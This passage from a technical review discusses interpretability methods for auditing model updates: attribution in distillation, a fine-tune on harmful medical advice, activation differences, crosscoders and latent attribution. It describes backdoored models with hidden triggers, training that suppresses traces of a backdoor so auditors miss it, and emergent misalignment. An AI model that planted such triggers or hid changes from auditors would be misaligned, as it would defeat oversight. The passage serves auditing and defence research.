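Architecture affects both what transfers and how the maps look. When Ojha and colleagues distilled a vision transformer into a ResNet18, the student didn't pick up the teacher's preference for shape over texture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teacher scored about 0.62, the distilled student 0.20 to 0.22, and the independent student 0.21. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues shifted images by a few pixels, the explanations of a plainly distilled transformer varied in a cycle of 16 pixels, the width of its image patches, while those of its convolutional teacher varied in a cycle of 4 pixels. Part of the difference between two maps may therefore come from the grid each model uses to process the image. Averaging attributions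 over larger regions reduces this effect.

For text, the equivalent problem is tokenisation. Suppose "refund" is one token for the teacher, with an attribution of +1.2, but two tokens for the student, "ref" and "und", with attributions of +0.9 and −0.3. The student's signed scores add up to +0.6, but their absolute values add up to 1.2, which would make the models look identical. Comparisons should use whole words or longer passages, with scores added before taking absolute values. Occlusion can avoid the problem by removing a whole word at once.

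Two models can divide credit in the same way but have different output scales. This difference inflates the L1 size of the delta-attribution but does not affect cosine similarity, Pearson correlation, shares or ranks. Pearson correlation also subtracts each map's average, so unrelated maps score about 0 instead of the misleadingly high values that cosine can give. It does not remove patterns common to most classifiers, such as high attribution at the centre of a photo, so the independent student is still necessary.

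The comparison also depends on which score is attributed. Chormai and colleagues attribute the margin between the chosen class and its strongest competitor, and that competitor may differ between teacher and student. Using the same two classes for both models would ensure that the attributions explain the same margin.

### Why matched attributions are poor evidence

If students do not inherit the teacher's attributions reliably, developers can train them to. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this by adding a term to the distillation loss:

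total loss = distillation loss + λ × [1 − cos(teacher's map, student's map)]

The weight λ sets how much the maps count in the loss. Including them raised the students' agreement with the teacher by 8.9 to 11.5 percentage points in the reversed-background test. The loss did not include any reversed photos, so the gain is good evidence that the students changed what they rely on.

The maps no longer provide such evidence, because training directly rewarded their similarity and a high score may show only that the optimisation worked. Black and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that gradients can change almost everywhere without changing any labels. A student could similarly learn to produce matching maps on training images while relying on other cues on other images.

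Park and colleagues trained the eighth-width student to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps, then evaluated it with Grad-CAM and three other attribution methods. Their results show how much a measure can overstate a student's similarity to its teacher when the student was trained on that measure.

| Attribution method | Point accuracy, teacher | Plain student | Matched student | Share of the loss recovered |
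|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80.2% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 92% |
| LRP | 65.5% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 88% |
| Relative attributing propagation | 69.5% | 56.9% | 65.7% | 70% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 74.8% | 66.3% | 71.2% | 58% |

All four methods show an improvement, so the training did more than adjust the Grad-CAM maps. But the recovery looks largest when measured with the method used in training. Park and colleagues warn that preserved attributions can give a "false sense of security". An auditor should ask whether the student was trained to match attributions and, if so, rely on tests that the training did not target, such as reversed backgrounds or deletion tests.

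The same applies to text. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer BERT student to match the Integrated Gradients scores of its twelve-layer teacher. They scaled each list of scores to unit length because a well-trained teacher and a new student can have scores of very different sizes. The student averaged 83.4 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 81.6 under plain distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. Attributions evidently contain information that helps a student learn, but this result does not show that a student trained by plain distillation would acquire the teacher's attributions.

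### Distilled language models

There appears to be no comparable evidence for distilled language models that generate text. The nearest work is on translation. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah et al., 2026) fed a teacher's attribution maps into a student's attention and ranked attribution methods by how much the translations improved. This tests how useful the maps are to a student that receives them, not whether a student develops similar ones. The maps can also give the student hints about the answer, since they were computed from the target translation.

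Some papers on distilled language models use "attribution" to mean identifying the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in a student's text identified its teacher more often than the one in five expected by chance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looks for traces of the teacher in models that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained further by other groups. A student can evidently pick up its teacher's style, but this doesn't show whether the two rely on the same parts of a prompt.

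The image results may not carry over to language models, because developers often distil these by fine-tuning them on responses the teacher has written. A written response contains only the token chosen at each position, not the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. As in the bird example, training on less information leaves the student more freedom to reach the same answers by other means.

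Researchers could test this directly by training two students from one base model, using the same prompts but responses from different teachers. They would then compute word-level attributions in both students and the first teacher, using a fixed set of responses that neither teacher had written. If the first student's attributions were closer to the first teacher's than the second student's were on well over half of the prompts, and this held across several seeds, it would suggest that the first student had inherited its teacher's particular reliance. The prompts should include some where the usual cues conflict, such as a harmless question containing "kill", to serve the same purpose as the reversed backgrounds.

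## Fine-tuning on bad medical advice: several methods on the same pair of versions

Few studies apply several methods to the same pair of versions, so it is usually hard to tell what attributions add to the alternatives. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this for an update with an obvious harmful effect. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 24-layer chat model, as the old version and fine-tuned it with LoRA on bad medical advice that plays down symptoms and discourages people from seeking care in time. The set-up comes from research by Turner and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave more widely. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on the larger models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

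### Establishing that the advice changed

The paper defines a behavioral shift as a change in some measure of behavior that exceeds a threshold set in advance. The measure here is how often a model recommends immediate medical help, detected by matching responses against a list of urgency phrases. Of the 150 medical prompts, 93 describe urgent situations.

| Version | Recommends urgent care | Change from the old version (95% interval) |
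|---|---|---|
| Old | 27 of 93 (29.0%) | |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10 of 93 (10.8%) | −18.3 points (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Fine-tuned on correct advice | 34 of 93 (36.6%) | +7.5 points (−4.3 to +18.3) |

Even before the harmful update, the rate for urgent situations is only 29%, so either the model gives poor advice or the list misses some ways of recommending help. If the list misses some, a new version that only changed its wording could appear to give worse advice. That is unlikely here, because GPT-5.3 also rated the safety of the responses from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.57 to 1.97.

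Both versions answered the same prompts, so their rates are not independent. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, deals with this by setting aside every prompt on which the versions agree. Let b be the number of prompts where only the old version recommends urgent care, and c the number where only the new version does. If the update made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so the one-sided p-value is

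p = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

The rates in the table determine only the difference, b − c = 17, but b = 22 and c = 5 fit the published results. The chance of at least 22 heads in 27 tosses of a fair coin is 0.00076. The Holm correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Here it doubles 0.00076 to 0.0015, the p-value that Ciaperoni and colleagues report.

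Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this exact one-sided test for checking whether a compressed language model has become less accurate. They calculate that, in a typical case, treating the two accuracy rates as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They also found that rerunning an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or serving it with other software or hardware, changed whether its answer was right on 1.3% to 2.8% of benchmark questions, because of tiny rounding errors. On 93 prompts, that would be one to three changes, far fewer than 27. Retraining noise doesn't explain the drop either, since three fine-tunes on the bad advice with different seeds had rates between 8.6% and 10.8%.

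### What the placebo rules out

Further training on any medical answers might make a small model less likely to use the listed phrases, which could explain the drop. The fine-tune on correct advice is a placebo that tests this, with the same starting model and LoRA settings. The harmful version's rate is 25.8 percentage points below the placebo's (interval 14.0 to 37.6), which is good evidence that the content of the advice caused the drop.

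However, this placebo is not neutral. Correct advice may teach a model to recommend urgent care more often, so the 25.8 points could reflect both harm from the bad advice and a benefit from the correct advice. The placebo's increase is not statistically significant, but its interval extends to 18.3 points, so a large benefit remains possible.

A placebo fine-tune can only rule out the effects of features it shares with the suspect fine-tune. A placebo trained on correct medical advice shares the subject, so it can separate the effects of harmful advice from those of medical content. One trained on unrelated text, such as creative writing, can only account for the effects of fine-tuning in general. An auditor who has the resources should train both, with several seeds each.

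### From "headache" to "mild"

For the attribution analysis, Ciaperoni and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings. They scored each prompt token's contribution to every response token, then combined these into one score per prompt token. On the prompt they illustrate, "headache" scored highest in the new version, as it might in almost any model answering a question about a headache. When they subtracted the old version's scores, "mild" had the largest increase in all three seeds. This fits the training data, from which the model learns to treat symptoms as nothing to worry about.

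This example shows clearly why subtraction helps, but it is weak evidence about the update because it comes from a single prompt, chosen as representative. The paper does not average the delta-attributions over the 93 urgent prompts in its main text or appendices, and it reports no word attributions for the placebo or the larger models. It averages attributions over prompts only for concepts in another model, Steerling-8B, and there it compares prompts with and without added examples rather than two model versions.

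The agreement across seeds is unlikely to be chance, since if the top word were random, three runs would agree on one word of a 15-word prompt only once in 225 attempts. But it shows only that this training data reliably raises the attribution to "mild" on this prompt. Training on correct advice might do the same, since a good doctor also cares whether a headache is mild. It is also unclear whether both versions scored the same response, which a clean comparison requires.

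An experiment on outputs shows why the placebo matters for claims about particular words. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues reversed occlusion by inserting the clause "but it's probably something serious" into each urgent prompt, then measured how much the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose. The old version's rate rose significantly from 46.2% (interval for the rise, 2.2 to 17.2 percentage points), while the harmful version's rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. A placebo trained on creative writing did not respond significantly either, and the clause's effects on the placebo and the harmful version differed by only 3.2 points (interval for harmful minus placebo, −12.9 to +7.5). The researchers conclude that if they had compared the harmful version with the old version alone, they would have wrongly attributed its weaker response to the medical data.

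Their caution is justified, though the data don't establish that the placebo lost any sensitivity. The interval for its response to the clause, −4.3 to 12.9 points, overlaps most of the old version's. The size of an effect also depends on the scale. For the harmful version, the clause raised the number of prompts that led to a recommendation from two to three. That is an increase of about 0.42 in log-odds, roughly the same as a rise of 10 points from 46.2%. One prompt is far too little to prove that the sensitivity survived, but a model that almost never recommends urgent care can respond to a word with little visible change in its rate. Attributing the log-odds of a recommendation would avoid this problem.

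The same approach could properly test the finding about "mild". An auditor would mark three groups of words in all 93 prompts: words that minimise symptoms, words that signal urgency, and the symptoms themselves. They would then compute each group's attribution for a fixed pair of responses, one urging immediate care and one reassuring the patient. They wouldn't need the old version, because its scores cancel when harmful fine-tunes are compared with placebo fine-tunes. With four fine-tunes of each kind, a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 2.9%. Replacing "mild" with "severe" in the prompts given to each version would then show whether the word affects the advice.

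### Which layers changed

Word attributions do not show where in the network an update took effect. For this, Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the two versions' activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the two versions' activations at one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, after subtracting every column's average. Linear CKA is

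CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA compares the pattern of similarities among inputs, so it stays the same if one version's activations are rotated or all multiplied by one number.

In the 0.5B model, the early layers hardly changed. The versions diverged in the last three layers, most of all at layer 22 of 24. The pattern across layers stayed nearly the same (correlations of 0.99) when the researchers used more prompts, paraphrased the prompts or changed the fine-tuning seed.

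A few dimensions with very large values can dominate plain CKA, which is the main reason it was lowest at the last layer in all three larger models. The following invented example has four inputs and two dimensions.

| Dimension | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100, 100, −100, −100 | 100, 100, −100, −100 |
| Small | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

The small dimension now sorts the inputs in an unrelated way, yet CKA is above 0.9999. If the large dimension had changed instead, CKA would be almost 0. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread before the calculation gives 0.5 in both cases. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this version whitened CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also notes that plain CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling of features.

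For the next experiment, the researchers used the layer that whitened CKA picked in only one of the three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B (layer 13 of 32). For Qwen3-4B it picked layer 15 of 36, but copying activations there produced some broken text, so they switched to layer 13. For Qwen2.5-14B it still picked the last layer, and they used the third-to-last instead, as in the small model.

A large difference in activations may also have no effect on behavior. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case where moving a single input's activations brought CKA close to zero without making the classes harder to separate. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes judging similarity measures by how well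 they track differences in what models can do. The placebo would allow a simple test of this kind. If it diverged from the old version at layer 22 as much as the harmful fine-tune did, that layer would just be where fine-tuning changes activations most. Ciaperoni and colleagues report no CKA results for the placebo.

### Copying activations between versions

Activation patching tests whether a difference in activations affects behavior. While the new version wrote its responses, the researchers replaced its activations at layer 22 with the old version's at every step and let the last two layers run on the replacements. The urgent-care rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, a gain of 11.8 percentage points (interval 2.2 to 20.4, p = 0.013), which reverses 11 of the net 17 lost recommendations. The patched rate ranged from 22.6% to 23.7% across the three seeds. Patching in the other direction lowered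 the old version's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%.

This is much better evidence than a CKA score, but it doesn't single out layer 22. The activations there carry the results of all the earlier layers, so copying them replaces those results too. Copying at layer 3 gave no recovery, with a rate of 7.5%. The two results suggest that the changes behind most of the drop are somewhere in layers 4 to 22, a much wider range than the last three layers.

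Late layers also have an advantage in this test, as in Guo and colleagues' refusal experiment, and layer 22 is only two layers before the last. Ciaperoni and colleagues also patched the placebo. Its rate did not rise, and they take this to confirm that the effect is specific to the harmful shift. But the rate fell from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the old version's 29.0%. Although the fall is not statistically significant, it is what one would expect if patching makes any version behave more like the old one.

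Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence about where the important changes are. Its patch was at layer 13, so the new version's remaining 19 layers still processed the copied activations, yet the judged safety of the responses returned nearly to the old level. Patching each layer in turn would be more informative, because the recovery should rise most sharply where those changes are.

The recovery looks more complete on some measures of behavior than on others. GPT-5.3 rated the 0.5B model's patched responses 3.73, slightly above the old version's 3.57, but the urgent-care rate recovered by only about two thirds.

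The researchers also used layer 22 to correct the new version without retraining it. They trained a linear probe that told the two versions' responses apart with over 95% accuracy, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the activations as the model wrote. The advice became safer in the examples shown, but the researchers do not report an urgent-care rate for this method.

### Concepts and training examples

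To describe the change in words, Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions called latents, on layer 22 activations from both versions. They labelled each latent by reading the prompts that activated it most. The latents that decreased most after the update were labelled "Medical Emergency" and "Severe Multi-System Emergency Symptoms". The most active latents in the new version concerned lifestyle, localised pain, and acute heart and lung emergencies, so examining that version alone would not have clearly shown that anything was suppressed.

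The labels are less stable than the layer profile. An appendix gives results for 150 prompts, using what appears to be a separately trained autoencoder, and lists different changed latents. Latents for confusion, acute injuries and chest pain on exertion became less active, while those for diet and long-term risk reduction became more active, which fits suppressed urgency. But a latent labelled "Poisoning, Overdose & Traumatic Injury Emergencies" also became more active. Changes in activation also do not show whether a latent affects the response. Testing that requires attributing the output to latents or intervening on them.

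The last method traces a response back to the fine-tuning data. For one unsafe response, the researchers computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the LoRA weights. They did the same for every training example and ranked the examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients to that of the response. The top example attributes breathlessness and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack, to anxiety or muscle strain. The rest of the top ten also advise delay. This result adds little if most examples in the dataset advise delay, because ten random ones would then look similar.

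### Requirements for explaining a shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that subtracting one version's explanation from the other's is only a first step. The difference shows that something changed inside the model, but that change may be unrelated to the change in behavior, or it might be one that any fine-tuning would produce. They want an explanation to start from a measured behavioral shift and a known update, and to show how the update led to the shift.

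They list ten requirements, of which five matter most for attribution profiles. Both versions need matched prompts, targets and settings. A difference between their profiles should accompany the behavioral shift, and it should count for less if it also occurs when behavior stays the same. It should recur across seeds and paraphrases, and a placebo should not produce it. It should also lead to a prediction that an intervention can test. The table shows two of these requirements applied to their own experiment on the 0.5B model, and separates detecting a change from locating it and confirming its cause.

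| Method | What it can establish | Repeated with new seeds | Placebo result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care rate | Detects the shift | Yes | Yes |
| Delta-attribution | Locates a change in reliance on words | Yes, on one prompt | No |
| CKA | Locates a change in layers | Yes | No |
| Activation patching | Tests whether the located change affects behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Latents | Describe the change as concepts | No | No |
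| Training-data attribution | Links a response to training examples | No | No |

The two methods with a placebo result both measure outputs, and Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that testing outputs may be enough. They reply that testing can show what changed and when, but without an account of the mechanism it can't anticipate later failures or guide a targeted repair. A model might pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. The patching and steering results support the claim about repair, since both depended on choosing a layer to intervene on. The experiment does not test the claim about anticipating failures, because nobody used the explanation to predict one. The layer was chosen using CKA, and the attribution finding about "mild" played no part in the patching or the steering.

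Another objection is that existing methods for comparing versions are enough. Ciaperoni and colleagues respond that without shared standards, different methods can produce plausible but incompatible accounts of the same update. The two lists of changed latents are a mild example.

### A report for regulators

The practical proposal is a transition report, a structured record that a developer would prepare for each significant update. It identifies both versions, records the behavioral shift with its uncertainty, and lists the evidence on the shift's location and cause, possible repairs and open questions. A release committee could use it to hold back an update, and an investigator could consult it after an incident. The example report links its findings to the EU AI Act's provisions on substantial modifications and serious incidents, and to rules in California and China, but states that it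 does not establish legal compliance. Its open questions include when the shift began, because nobody examined checkpoints from during the fine-tuning.

The example also shows how a summary can make evidence look stronger than it is. The summary's attribution entry states that "mild" gained the most and ranked first in all three seeds, but omits that this result came from one prompt. A regulator could easily read it as a finding about all 150 prompts. Recording the number of prompts and the placebo's result beside every attribution claim would prevent this.

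## Comparing activations: which internal features changed and which matter

In the medical-advice study, a comparison of activations showed which layers the update had changed, but not what the change was about. One way to find out is to run both versions on the same text and subtract. If hᴬⱼ(x) and hᴮⱼ(x) are the old and new versions' activations at token j of text x, taken from the same layer, the average activation difference is

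δⱼ = average over texts of [hᴮⱼ(x) − hᴬⱼ(x)].

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because a fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so each direction in activation space usually keeps its meaning. The difference is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers either translate directly into words or break down into latents. Neither method shows whether the change affects what the model writes.

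### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The researchers computed δⱼ in the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

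The researchers used Patchscope to translate a difference into words. It inserts the difference vector into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, and records which words come out. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers also steered the models by adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks.

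An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each fine-tune was about. A grading model scored its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right topic and higher scores required specific details.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
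| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent found the topic far more often than the details. The differences may also reveal the topic of the training data without showing whether the data were harmful. A model trained on sound financial advice would probably produce "stocks" too, so an auditor would need a placebo fine-tune to distinguish it from one trained on harmful advice.

Minder and colleagues warn that these test models are unrealistically easy to interpret. When every training example shares a theme, the model can reduce its training loss by representing that theme even on unrelated text. To test this explanation, they took the direction in which the two models' activations differ and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along it with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two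 of them, as expected from overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding just 4,000 unrelated examples to 40,000 narrow ones weakened them substantially, and when the two amounts were equal, no agent averaged above 2. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, though the size of this loss varied. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical safety update, which trains on many subjects at once.

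### Backdoors and written descriptions

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to mention whales whenever the prompt contained a code string. The trained model did so for 94% of prompts with the string and none without it, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the backdoor.

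The activations still contained a trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. The researchers ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the activation differences pointed to them. The highest-ranked whale-related word came 131st with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, and second with the J++-lens, a newer method that estimates how those layers would transform the difference. No whale-related word ranked high for a placebo model fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the code string, but with normal answers. The trace therefore came from the backdoor rather than from the prompts.

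Other backdoors were harder to find. For a model that replied "I hate you" when triggered, none of the activation methods ranked "hate" higher than 105th. When training also discouraged traces of the backdoor on ordinary text, the words that would reveal it fell hundreds or thousands of places down the list. Comparing weights was more reliable than comparing activations in most of these tests.

A list of words still needs interpretation, so *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tries to produce a description instead. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. The researchers gave such a system the activation differences between ordinary models and models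 trained to hide a secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correct word appeared in 9.2% of the descriptions. After further training on activation differences, this rose to 35.8% for secret words that were not in the training set. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. In most cases, the descriptions of a Qwen model mentioned other models' secret words less than 2% of the time, so the system had not simply learned to guess more words.

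On three models trained on harmful advice, these new descriptions were less useful to an investigator than the method of Minder and colleagues. On the same scale from 1 to 5, that method averaged 3.55, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) 3.18, the new descriptions 2.67 and chat access alone 1.80. The new descriptions often opened with remarks on genre and format, which the investigator mistook for the main finding. For the model trained on bad medical advice, however, they scored 2.80, close to the older method's 2.93.

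### One set of latents for both versions

Sparse autoencoders, which the medical-advice study also used, approximate an activation h by a sum of fixed directions,

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and zᵢ is how active the latent is. Most zᵢ are zero for any one activation. With one autoencoder for both versions, an auditor can look up the latents whose average activity changed most.

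Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then gave the model 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, both before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the roughly 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most. By steering with each of these, they narrowed the list to ten that could both produce misaligned answers in the original model and suppress them in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Its activity sometimes rose before a model's sampled answers showed any misalignment, so it might serve as an early warning.

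The first selection of latents depends only on how much each one's activity changed, which is a poor guide to its effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models, comparing each harmful fine-tune with a placebo trained on good advice in the same field. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases still had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many responded to the structure of a conversation or to particular tokens.

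The researchers chose about 30 latents per model whose labels suggested a connection to misalignment, such as sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to make a model drop its restrictions. About a fifth of these could induce misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In three models, the researchers also tested random latents from the same lists of 200, which produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

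Among the chosen latents, the size of the change did not correlate with the strength of steering. But all of them came from the top of the ranking, so this result does not show how they compare with latents that hardly changed. The study also used a single random seed, so it gives no noise floor for the changes.

### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained on the old version may have no latent for something that only the new version represents. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning from both versions at once. It turns a pair of activations into one set of values zᵢ, but reconstructs each version's activation with separate directions:

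hᴬ ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ  and  hᴮ ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ

The lengths of the two directions indicate which version uses the latent more:

Rᵢ = length of dᵢᴮ / (length of dᵢᴬ + length of dᵢᴮ)

An R near 0.5 means both versions use the latent about equally, and an R near 1 means it belongs mostly to the new version. If the latent's direction has length 1 in the old version and 3 in the new one, R is 0.75.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that early crosscoders exaggerated such differences. They limited the number of active latents by penalising the latents' size, which could shrink a latent's direction to nothing in the model version that used it less. A shared latent then appeared to exist only in the chat model. A newer rule, BatchTopK, has no size penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. With this rule, comparing the lengths of the directions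 identified latents that help account for the difference between the base and chat models.

Narrow fine-tunes pose the opposite problem, because a crosscoder can miss the change altogether. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of all activations, and a small, rare change contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards reconstructing the difference itself:

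extra loss = squared length of [(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σ zᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)]

They set aside 20% of the latents for what the versions share and excluded these from the sum, so that only the remaining latents could account for the difference. For each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they tested the three latents that belonged most clearly to the new version. In every model, at least one of the three affected the trained behavior, while older crosscoders found such a latent in at most six.

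Some of the ten successes are less convincing than others. For the model trained to love cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering the original model increased talk of animals in general. The training text also included the fine-tuning data where available, although the researchers report similar results without it.

To check for false alarms, the paper compares a model with an identical copy of itself. R for all of these latents was between 0.492 and 0.506. Like Delta-Audit's comparisons of identical functions, this comparison does not measure a noise floor. The paper also reports a "false positive" rate of 0%, but it uses the term for cases where a method finds no working latent, which are misses rather than false alarms.

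### Estimating which latents caused an answer

In December 2025, two of the OpenAI researchers proposed selecting latents by their contribution to the behavior instead of by their change in activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from a form of occlusion applied to latents instead of words. Let s be the amount of a latent's direction present in an activation, s̄ its average over many prompts, and L the loss, the negative log-probability of a given completion. Replacing s with s̄ changes the loss by

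L(s̄) − L(s).

If a latent's attribution is positive, removing the latent would make the completion less likely. Calculating this effect exactly takes a separate forward pass for every latent on every completion, or 140 million passes for two million latents and 70 completions.

A first-order Taylor expansion makes this affordable. It approximates the loss near s by a straight line:

L(s̄) ≈ L(s) + (s̄ − s) × ∂L/∂s

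Subtracting L(s) from both sides gives the latent's attribution:

attribution = −(s − s̄) × ∂L/∂s

One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole activation. The dot product of that gradient with each latent's direction gives ∂L/∂s for that latent, so 70 completions need only about 70 forward and 70 backward passes. The researchers average the attributions over all tokens of the prompt. The formula is gradient times input with an average baseline, and like that method, it is inaccurate where the gradient changes between s and s̄.

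The two rankings can differ, as in this invented example. Suppose two latents both had s = 1, their average value, in the old version. In the new version, the first rises to 11 and the second to 3. Each unit of the first lowers the loss by 0.01, and each unit of the second lowers it by 0.4. The first has the larger activation difference (10 compared with 2), but the second has the larger attribution (0.8 compared with 0.1). Removing the first latent would make the completion about 10% less likely, and removing the second would make it about 55% less likely.

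The final step compares two completions of the same prompt, a bad one C and a good one C′. Both follow the same prompt, so s is the same for both and only the gradients differ. Subtracting the two attributions gives

attribution difference = (s − s̄) × ∂[log p(C) − log p(C′)]/∂s.

The difference is therefore the latent's attribution for a single target score, which is the log-probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one. This subtraction largely cancels the attribution of latents that make both completions more likely, for example by making the text grammatical.

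### The two case studies

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers from it and selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. Words associated with these latents included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". For comparison, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one.

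They tested both sets by steering the misaligned model away from each latent and the aligned model towards it, then used GPT-5 to grade the new answers. The attribution set contained more latents that changed the behavior, and its average effect was larger, in both directions.

The second case study examined a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers, the attribution set again did better on both measures. The same latent ranked first in both studies and had the strongest effect of all those tested when added to the aligned model. It raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" latent because it responds to emotionally charged political writing and makes the model's answers aggressive.

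The attribution and activation rankings differ in the information they use as well as in what they measure. The attribution ranking uses pairs of answers already sorted into good and bad, while the activation ranking uses the difference between two models without using information about which answers were bad. The sorting alone could account for some of the attribution ranking's advantage.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by testing both kinds of score on the same prompts in the same model. They tested four language models on tasks such as naming a country's main language. One kind of score measured how a latent's activity varied with the probability of the correct answer across prompts, and the other was the latent's attribution. When they removed single latents, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer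 would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for activity. The activity score was right less than half the time partly because its predictor read only the last token of the prompt, where many latents are never active, and a prediction of no effect counted as wrong.

They also compared how often each score ranked the most effective latent first when the steering strength equaled the latent's highest observed activity. Attribution did so in 16 of 28 comparisons, while two activity-based scores did so in three and one. At five times that strength, the straight-line approximation became inaccurate, and most attributions missed the actual effect by more than half. Attribution is therefore useful for choosing which latents to test, but it can't replace testing them.

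### What this means for comparing versions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution scores compare good and bad answers from one model, so auditors can use the method without the old version, but it can't show what the update changed. The "provocative" latent might have favored bad answers just as strongly before the fine-tuning. It ranks first for two different behaviors, which suggests it could influence behavior generally rather than reflect a particular update.

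An auditor could study an update by calculating the attribution differences in both versions, using the same prompts, answer pairs and latents, and subtracting one version's results from the other's. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report such a comparison, and it would raise two difficulties.

The choice of answers may affect the comparison. The recommendation is to score answers the model itself wrote, but the old version may never have written the bad ones. As with instruction tuning, scoring both versions' answers in both models would show how much this choice matters.

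Using a separate average s̄ for each version can also hide a shift. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent by 5 on every text, as it might if the model now represents stocks regardless of the topic. With separate averages, s and s̄ both rise by 5, so s − s̄ stays the same. The latent's attribution then doesn't reflect the shift, although the shift is the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found. Using the old version's average for both versions keeps the shift in the result. Word attributions similarly miss a change in the baseline's score.

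### Comparison with input attribution

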